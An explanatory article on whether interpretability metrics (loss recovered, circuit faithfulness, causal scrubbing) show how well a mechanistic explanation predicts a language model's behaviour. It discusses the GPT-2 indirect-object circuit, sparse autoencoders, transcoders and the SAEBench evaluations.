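# Do loss-recovered and faithfulness scores show how well a mechanistic explanation predicts a model's behaviour?

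## What would it mean for a score to track predictive power?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, and a mechanistic explanation is an account of which parts produce a particular behaviour and how. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers design the procedure that sets those values, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, so a network can work well without the people who trained it understanding how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals.

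Researchers seldom grade explanations by that standard directly. They mostly use proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for the quality of interest. The usual ones are loss recovered, faithfulness and the causal scrubbing score, which measure how much of a model's output is preserved when researchers test the explanation inside the model. A high score might mean that the explanation also predicts what the model will do on untested text, but it might show much less than that.

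### What the scores are applied to

Most of this work concerns language models called transformers. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the classic work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

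A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. The most studied one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object. The paper traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads and describes in words the three steps they carry out: finding all the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Some heads detect the repetition, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

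Heads and neurons are not always good units for an explanation, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap slightly. To try to separate the overlapping directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is either active or inactive on a given token. The sum is called the reconstruction, and it approximates the original activation.

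To find out whether a part of the model matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its activation with something else and watch the output. Suppose a name mover is about to write "Mary". Zero ablation sets its activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the activation's usual value as a rough constant. Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts. If those prompts contain different names, the average loses the particular name but keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name comes next. Resampling uses the activation from one other prompt, so the head writes what it would have written in a sentence about Gary and Nora, for example. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend taking the replacement from a second prompt,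 because researchers can choose exactly what differs between the two prompts and because zeros and averages tend to push the model further from its normal state.

The three scores apply these replacements to different kinds of explanation. Loss recovered is a score for an SAE. Researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text, on a scale that runs from an ablated model to the intact one. Faithfulness is a score for a circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the intact model's. For IOI, they measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". In the intact GPT-2 small this averages 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of it. Causal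 scrubbing is a score for a hypothesis that also states what information each component carries. Researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. In all three cases, researchers run a simplified model, with part of the original computation replaced or removed according to the explanation.

### What counts as predicting

An explanation has predictive power to the extent that someone can use it to predict accurately what the intact model will do on inputs that nobody used to find the explanation.

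The explanation should predict what the model actually does, including its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores a circuit against the model's own choice, whether or not that choice was correct. This makes little difference on ordinary IOI sentences, where GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so always predicting the correct name works very well. But when Wang and colleagues tried passages with an extra sentence in the middle that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), that prediction failed in 23.4% of cases because the model ranked John higher.

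How much an explanation helps people predict a model also depends on how well they could predict it without the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines explanation utility as the share of held-out cases in which people predict the model correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. On ordinary IOI sentences, a person who knows English and assumes the model is competent already scores about 99.3%, so even a perfect explanation could add only 0.7 percentage points. Prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds are therefore a poor test of predictive power, however well a circuit scores on them.

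A poor choice of prompts can do worse damage by giving the same score to two explanations that make different predictions on other prompts. Suppose one researcher thinks a model does the IOI task by outputting the name that occurs once, and another thinks it outputs the name in second place. Both rules give Mary for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and both are right on every prompt with the names in this order. If a simplified model is built for each rule, and both models put the same confidence in their answers, any score that compares outputs on these prompts will be the same for both, however many prompts of this form are used. If the first two names are reversed, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is still Mary. The first rule still gives Mary, but the second gives John and is wrong on every prompt of this kind.

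Wang and colleagues guarded against this confusion by using both name orders, but position still mattered. Some heads in the circuit steer the name movers away from the repeated name, partly by its identity (the name is John) and partly by its position (the repeated name first stood here). When Wang and colleagues reversed only the positional information, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the identity information lowered the difference to 1.77. The three-step account does not mention position. Averaging over both name orders can also hide differences. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the circuit's faithfulness is consistently higher with John first than with Mary first.

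### Running an explanation and reasoning from it

So far, "the explanation predicts" has meant two different things. One is running the simplified model on a new input and reading off its output. The other is reasoning from the written explanation to predict what the original model will do on that input, without running anything.

People who say they understand a mechanism usually mean that they can predict behaviour by reasoning about it, and the usual scores do not test this. Researchers compute loss recovered without using the labels on the latents, so the number would be the same if every label were wrong. The faithfulness of the IOI circuit likewise depends on which heads it includes, not on the three-step explanation of what they do. Causal scrubbing comes closer, since the content of the hypothesis determines which swaps are allowed, but the score still comes from running a modified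 network. A "circuit" that contains the entire model has perfect faithfulness and predicts perfectly when run, but it explains nothing.

Reasoning from the written account and running the circuit can also give contradictory forecasts. If the IOI sentence mentions Mary once more in the middle, both names occur twice. On the written account, the model should fail, because it discards every repeated name and none is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on 200 such prompts and found an average logit difference of 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the intact model. So reasoning predicted a failure that mostly did not happen, and running the circuit overstated how well the model would do. Wang and colleagues' own use of the written account looks better. They predicted that a second mention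 of Mary would cause errors, which was right about the direction of the effect but overstated its size. Errors rose from 0.7% to 23.4% with the extra mention of Mary, and were 0.4% with an extra mention of John.

A direct test of reasoning from an explanation needs an observer to do the reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations that language models give of their own answers, but its design would also work for mechanistic explanations. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a closely related question. A good explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

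### Three things "tracks" can mean

The claim that a score tracks predictive power could mean that a high score implies good prediction, so that we can rely on a circuit with 95% faithfulness. It could also mean that a higher score implies better prediction, so that going from 80% to 90% improves accuracy somewhat. Or it could mean that choosing by score yields the best available explanation. Automated circuit discovery depends on this last claim, because researchers use the score to guide the search and often to choose which candidate to publish.

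None of these guarantees the others. Every circuit that scores above 90% might predict well, but without the higher-scoring ones predicting better. The score would then work as a pass mark but not help in choosing among the circuits that pass. Or a score might rank a pool of circuits perfectly by how well they predict, even though the best of them predicts little better than chance.

A score can order candidate circuits well overall and still be a poor way to choose one. Suppose there are a hundred candidates. For ninety-nine of them, predictive accuracy always rises with the score, but the remaining one has the highest score and the worst accuracy. The rank correlation between score and accuracy is then 0.94, and only 2% of pairs are in the wrong order, yet picking the top scorer means picking the least accurate circuit. If a score has a flaw, a search that optimises hard for the score may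 well find such a candidate.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the choice directly. They compare two circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit keeps more of the model and might preserve more behaviour for that reason alone. They call the pair misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness is worse at reproducing the intact model's answers on held-out prompts. This definition is clear, but it is a fairly lenient test of predictive power. The held-out prompts come from the same tasks, and Geng and colleagues get the circuit's answers by running it with resampled activations in the rest of the model, so nobody has to predict the answers by reasoning from an explanation.

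### Two criteria from outside

Judging a score requires a standard that is independent of the score. The definition by Sharkey and colleagues provides two: how well an explanation predicts behaviour on new kinds of input, and how useful it is for practical goals.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow terms from the philosophy of science for the first of these. They call an explanation accurate if it makes the data its author already had probable, and fruitful if it does the same for data the author had not seen. The unseen data may be in-distribution, meaning the same kind of input (new names in the same sentence patterns), or out-of-distribution, meaning a different kind (the names reversed, or a sentence added). In the two-rule example, only out-of-distribution prompts distinguish the rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit researchers give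 fruitfulness too little attention, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that experiments that replace activations do not support claims about behaviour on prompts other than those used.

Usefulness means success on a downstream task, such as detecting a concept, steering a model's outputs or removing a bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as one form of fruitfulness, but it can differ from predictive power because most practical uses change the model, while forecasting does not. For example, researchers have found a single direction in activation space that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction captures everything about how the model represents refusal. Someone could steer with it and still mispredict refusals on unfamiliar requests. Conversely, a circuit might predict a behaviour perfectly but consist of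 heads that the model also uses for other tasks, so deleting it to remove the behaviour would impair those tasks too.

The right score may also depend on how the explanation is used. In experiments with *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and applying circuits, faithfulness computed by patching in activations was sometimes negatively correlated with how well a model kept its performance after pruning, which deletes the parts that the circuit analysis ranks as unimportant. The sign of the correlation varied by task. Faithfulness under ablation did predict how much performance a model kept after quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and deletes nothing.

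## What does loss recovered measure?

Researchers don't usually train SAEs to maximise loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic SAE as two equations and a training objective:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation, a list of numbers, h is the list of latent values, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁ and b₁ are adjustable numbers that turn the activation into latents. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary's directions, and b₂ is a constant added to every reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes those latents inactive. The first term of the objective is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent values, weighted by λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep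 only the k largest latents.

This objective takes no account of the model's output. An error that changes the next word costs exactly as much as an equally large error that makes no difference to the later layers. Researchers therefore also compute:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

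Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the SAE has 3.3, and the zero-ablated model has 12. Loss recovered is then (3.3 − 12) / (3.0 − 12), or 96.7%. If researchers use mean ablation instead, the baseline loss might be 7, and loss recovered for the same SAE falls to (3.3 − 7) / (3.0 − 7), or 92.5%.

The zero baseline is very easy to beat. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the zero-ablated model in this example does worse than random guessing. Even mean ablation would score 56% on this scale.

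For SAEs trained at the same place in the same model, changing the baseline rescales the scores without changing their order. Scores from different places are harder to compare, because zeroing removes more of the model's computation in some places than in others. Zeroing the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, removes the contributions of all the earlier layers, while zeroing a single attention layer removes only that layer's contribution. If zeroing the attention layer raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.6, an SAE that raised it to 3.3 would score 50%, although it increases the loss by as much as the SAE that scored 96.7%. Zero ablation is still in use, for example in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which reports loss recovered on this basis for two small open models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

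### From loss to training compute

A better baseline solves only part of the problem, because equal reductions in loss do not represent equal gains in ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that reducing a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. At 10 the model is barely better than chance, while at 3 it already predicts well and further improvements are hard to find. Loss recovered gives both reductions the same weight. In the example above, any SAE that leaves the model with a loss below 4 scores at least 89%.

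Scores therefore bunch together near the top. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ten times as much training data raised one SAE's loss recovered from 97.2% to 97.7%. This 0.5-point gain removed about a fifth of the remaining damage.

Some researchers instead convert the loss into the compute needed to train an ordinary model that reaches the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. This uses a scaling law, an equation fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is L = E + K·C^(−γ), where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, K sets the scale and γ sets how fast the loss falls. Solving for compute gives C = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ). Since γ is small, the exponent 1/γ is large, so a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in compute. *Internal Data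 Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which uses this formula to study the effect of repeated training text, finds that a 2 to 4% rise in loss is equivalent to losing roughly 19 to 33% of the compute.

Taking E = 2.0 and γ = 0.15 purely for illustration, the SAE that scored 96.7% leaves its model as good as one trained with 17% of the original compute. With E = 1.0, the figure would be 39%. The result depends heavily on the floor E, which nobody observes directly, and fitting the law takes several training runs. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* had six, barely enough to estimate three unknowns.

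The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4's residual stream. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This was one SAE at one layer. An explanation that follows a computation through the network needs reconstructions at many layers, which could degrade the model's performance further.

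Few papers have reported compute equivalents since. The most detailed recent figures come from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). They decomposed the weights, rather than the activations, of a small four-layer language model into about 10,000 active parts. They then ran the model with different parts switched off and found the point in the original training run where it had the same loss. The last column below adds loss recovered, calculated with an assumed zero-ablated loss of 11.

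| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training compute | Loss recovered if H₀ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.3% |

The last two columns can't both be a natural measure of how much of the model survives. Compute is probably closer to what people have in mind, but Bushnaq and colleagues took their percentages from one training run, and a model stopped partway through a long run may be worse than one trained efficiently with the same compute. They warn that comparisons between models, including their own comparison with GPT-4, assume that both were trained about equally efficiently. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A model damaged by an SAE might keep some rare skills that a weaker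 model with the same loss never had, and fail at easy things the weaker model does well.

### What the reconstruction gets wrong

Loss recovered also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose that token is "Mary", and the intact model gives it 20% but gives "John" 60%. With the SAE inserted, the model still gives "Mary" 20% but now gives "Sarah" 60%. The loss is unchanged, but anyone who used the model with the SAE to predict the intact model's top answer would wrongly predict "Sarah". KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero only if they all match.

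In March 2024 Wes Gurnee used both measures to check whether SAE errors behave like ordinary noise. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activation. If only the size of the error mattered, the two replacements should have done about equal harm. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on attention layers.

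Random points are a poor baseline for judging how damaging an SAE's errors are. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random step goes mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with more realistic noise. They took the difference between two other real activations and moved the original activation by the same distance in that direction. They reproduced Gurnee's finding that SAE errors do more damage than random points, but most of the gap disappeared when they used the realistic noise instead. At layer 6 the SAEs did about as much damage as this noise, while other layers varied considerably.

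So the claim that SAE errors are abnormally harmful has mostly not held up, at least for GPT-2 small. The measurements behind it still show that an error's size is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. Lee and Heimersheim also looked at SAEs trained directly to preserve the model's output, which generally have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. An SAE can therefore have a high loss recovered even if it reconstructs the activation rather inaccurately, and a high score doesn't establish whether the later layers still do the same computation.

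Even the size of the error can be misleading. Researchers usually report it as variance explained, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside a single direction unexplained. A few enormous values put about 99.9% of the variance in this model's activations along this direction, which is easy to reconstruct. Removing that direction before training the SAEs and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the affected models by up to 44%. The effect is milder in many published SAEs, partly because their developers rescale the activations first.

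The same work gives a reason to doubt that a well-scoring SAE has found the single correct set of parts in a model. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. Of the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most, about 47 had no close match in another run. These SAEs reconstruct the activations about equally well, so reconstruction scores are no basis for preferring one list of important latents over another.

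Making SAEs bigger may not eliminate their errors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) studied this in two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict an SAE's error from the activation. The function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, so the error is not pure noise. The predictable part shrinks as SAEs grow, which suggests that it contains concepts for which smaller SAEs have no latent. The rest stays roughly constant in the middle layers if the number of active latents is held fixed. Adding each part back into the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the part that larger SAEs don't remove also affects the model's predictions.

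Narrower training data seems to make an SAE's errors smaller but not more predictable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on clinical text alone. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of the remaining error was unpredictable.

Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. This matters for prediction because loss recovered averages over tokens. An SAE that scores 97% may reconstruct most text almost perfectly and some kinds of text badly, and a larger SAE with a better average may do badly on the same kinds of text.

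Some circuits built from SAE latents also include the SAE's reconstruction error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the activation as the sum of the active directions plus an error term ε, which becomes an "error node" when researchers include it in the circuit. This sum equals the activation exactly, however bad the SAE is. A circuit with error nodes can therefore preserve the model's output even when much of the computation depends on error terms that nobody has explained.

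### A low error with the wrong mechanism

Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having a separate dictionary entry for each activation. Its loss recovered would be 100%, but it would be a lookup table. It would contain no information about what different activations have in common, and it would be no use for activations outside the table.

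Real SAEs are too small for that, but a milder form of memorisation can occur in transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it models the layer's computation and not just the activations at one point. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this makes a big difference, because a transcoder can give the right outputs by a method that the original layer does not use, whereas an SAE only has to describe what the activations contain.

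Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, built an example in which the correct method is known. The layer to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. It uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Most numbers in the training data are zero, and the others are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

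Olah then repeated one input, p, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. p has a 1 in the first three places and zeros everywhere else. The correct output is p itself, which the original layer computes with three separate neurons. The transcoder learned a single latent that activates on p and outputs all of it. Its latents for the first three numbers also changed so that they no longer activated on p.

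Computing the output for p without memorising it takes three active latents, whereas memorising it takes one, so the sparsity penalty makes training favour memorisation if p is common enough. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on the product of the two. The transcoder's output on p is right, so its error on the training data stays low, but the explanation is still false because the original layer doesn't treat p specially.

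The difference shows up when an input is close to p but not identical to it. Suppose the new latent's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On p the sum is 3, so the latent outputs (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the third number drops to 0.5, the layer's true output is (1, 1, 0.5), but the latent gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) because it makes all three outputs depend on the sum, whereas each output of the original layer depends on a single input. Other latents might make up some of the difference. Olah examined the mechanism and did not measure accuracy on such inputs. The toy model therefore shows how a replacement that scores well could fail on unfamiliar data, but it gives no estimate of how often real ones do.

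Olah tried to fix this by adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, the only nonzero entries in the original layer's Jacobian link each of the first three outputs to its own input, while the memorising latent adds entries that link the three numbers to one another. With the penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, although some of the other latents remained slightly off.

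However, a transcoder can sometimes satisfy the penalty with barely active latents that have large weights, which change the Jacobian but have little effect on the output. Matching the Jacobian perfectly also may not be desirable in real models, because neurons that take part in several concepts at once add effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary.

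Later work has found other ways for a transcoder to go wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose latents can write to several later layers. In a toy model that computes its answer in several steps, such a transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties encourage this. The paper's evidence from real language models is weaker. It shows that different types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, so at least one of the circuits must be misleading.

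*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the Jacobian comparison to Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The transcoder's latents agreed with the original layer mainly when they were near-copies of individual neurons. The others matched it poorly and varied more between training runs. The poor match and the variation together make it hard to treat these latents as parts of the layer's own computation, although, given Olah's warning about blurring, a poor match doesn't prove that a latent is spurious.

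Shabalin and Piotrowski tried keeping only a layer's most active neurons and passing the result through a trained linear correction. This method reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better, as measured by KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the correction was trained partly on KL divergence.

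### What a low score rules out

A low loss recovered is easier to interpret than a high one. Every later layer works from the reconstruction, so if the predictions become much worse, the reconstruction has either lost something the model uses or added something that interferes. In both cases, the active latents do not account for the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any replacement for part of a model, and describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Karvonen and colleagues say the same of SAEs and add that small improvements in reconstruction do not necessarily make an SAE more useful in practice.

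Mean ablation is a natural lower limit for this test. If a model does no better with an SAE's reconstruction than with a constant average, the reconstruction gives the model no usable information about the particular text, and no set of labels for the latents can explain what the model does with that text. In the earlier example, such an SAE would still have scored 56% against zero ablation.

An SAE with a poor average score may still be useful for some purposes. One trained on clinical notes might do badly on ordinary web pages but preserve everything that matters for a question about medication. Researchers would have to measure the loss on clinical text before ruling out an explanation based on it of how a model answers such questions.

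## Do autoencoders with better reconstruction perform better on practical tasks?

People who design new SAEs usually try to improve reconstruction without using more active latents. To test whether this helps with anything else, Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them in eight ways. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and reconstruct activations from the middle of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their average number of active latents per token (L0) ranges from about 20 to 1,000. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from design, size and L0.

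| Score | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it uses the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can label a latent from examples and then use the label to predict which new passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier detects a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents |
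| Absorption | How often a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something (the country Paris is in) and leave others alone (the language people speak there) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge without damaging other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier |
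| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

In one SCR test, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier partly learns gender. They then delete the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If deleting the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained without the bias gets 95%, the SCR score is (74 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 0.4.

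Some of these scores are closer to practical tasks than others. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. None of the scores involves predicting what the model will write in response to a new kind of input, so SAEBench provides evidence about how useful autoencoders are, but little about how well they help predict the model's behaviour.

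Karvonen and colleagues conclude from comparing rankings that reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably indicate performance on the other scores. Neither the SAEBench paper nor its appendices give a correlation coefficient between loss recovered and any other score.

The basic ReLU design described in the previous section had the worst loss recovered, and it also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The order of the other designs depended on the measure. Gated SAEs had a higher loss recovered than P-anneal SAEs but did worse on absorption. The clearest reversal was for Matryoshka SAEs, which came fifth of seven on loss recovered when L0 was below 100. But at 65,000 latents and the usual values of L0, they were the best design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and the best or nearly the best on sparse probing.

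### How better reconstruction can make latents worse

Absorption is a plausible cause of the reversal because it improves reconstruction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the matching latent did not activate on "Lily" because another latent specialised in that name.

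Suppose the activation on "Lily" is the sum of a direction for female words and a direction for the name itself. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to be active. If the "Lily" latent's direction already includes the female part, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents can then use the other one for something else and improve its overall reconstruction. But the "female words" latent is now inactive on "Lily", so its label is wrong there, and a researcher who deletes it to remove information about gender will leave that information in place wherever "Lily" appears.

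Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce the incentive for absorption by training several dictionaries at once, each inside the next. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that discourages unused latents, the objective is:

training loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

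Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over the dictionary sizes. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to give every name its own, so its latent for female words has to activate on "Lily" too. The larger dictionaries contain the same latent, and switching it off on "Lily" would make the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, which chooses active latents in the same way but has no nesting. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. With more active latents, loss recovered was about the same for the two designs, even though the Matryoshka SAE still explained less variance. The reversal is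 therefore clearer for variance explained than for loss recovered.

### Other ways to improve reconstruction

A larger dictionary also improves reconstruction. In SAEBench, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs with up to a million latents.

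Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SCR fell only because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They deleted anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, and most designs still did worse at the larger size. They suspect that larger dictionaries split general concepts into overly specific latents. They also trained every size on the same amount of text, so the largest SAEs may have been further from fully trained.

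Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) also raises loss recovered and generally improves RAVEL, TPP and absorption scores. However, it often makes individual latents harder to label, and SCR and sparse probing scores tend to be best at moderate L0. Among SAEs with very different L0, reconstruction and usefulness could therefore have almost any relationship, depending on the task.

As an SAE trains for longer, its reconstruction improves and so do most of its other scores, with much of the gain coming in the first 50 million tokens. Loss recovered can therefore be a reasonable guide to whether an SAE has trained for long enough, even if it is a poor guide to which design to use.

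### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with easily labelled latents are better for steering, where researchers push a model's activations along a latent's direction to change its output. (This is a different group from the one that studied IOI.) They tested 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used the automated interpretability score and did not test loss recovered, so their results cannot show whether better reconstruction helps with steering.

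For each SAE, they sampled 100 labelled latents and steered the model with each one while it responded to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls the whole score down.

Wang and colleagues compared how SAEs ranked on interpretability and on steering using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. When they compared SAEs only with others of similar sparsity,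 the average tau fell to 0.17 and its interval included zero, so some of the overall association may come from sparsity.

They then looked for latents that steer especially well by choosing those that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This raised the average steering score from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the model. They report a tau of −0.07 after the selection and describe the link between interpretability and usefulness as having vanished.

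That description is too strong, because the second tau uses the percentage improvement from selecting latents, not the final steering score. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second only 100%, but the second still steers better. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs did not benefit more from careful selection, though they might still steer better after it.

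### Testing the benchmark

When a proxy metric disagrees with a downstream score, the downstream score may be wrong. An early version of SAEBench found that ReLU SAEs had unusually little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They think the original result came from many latents that never activated.

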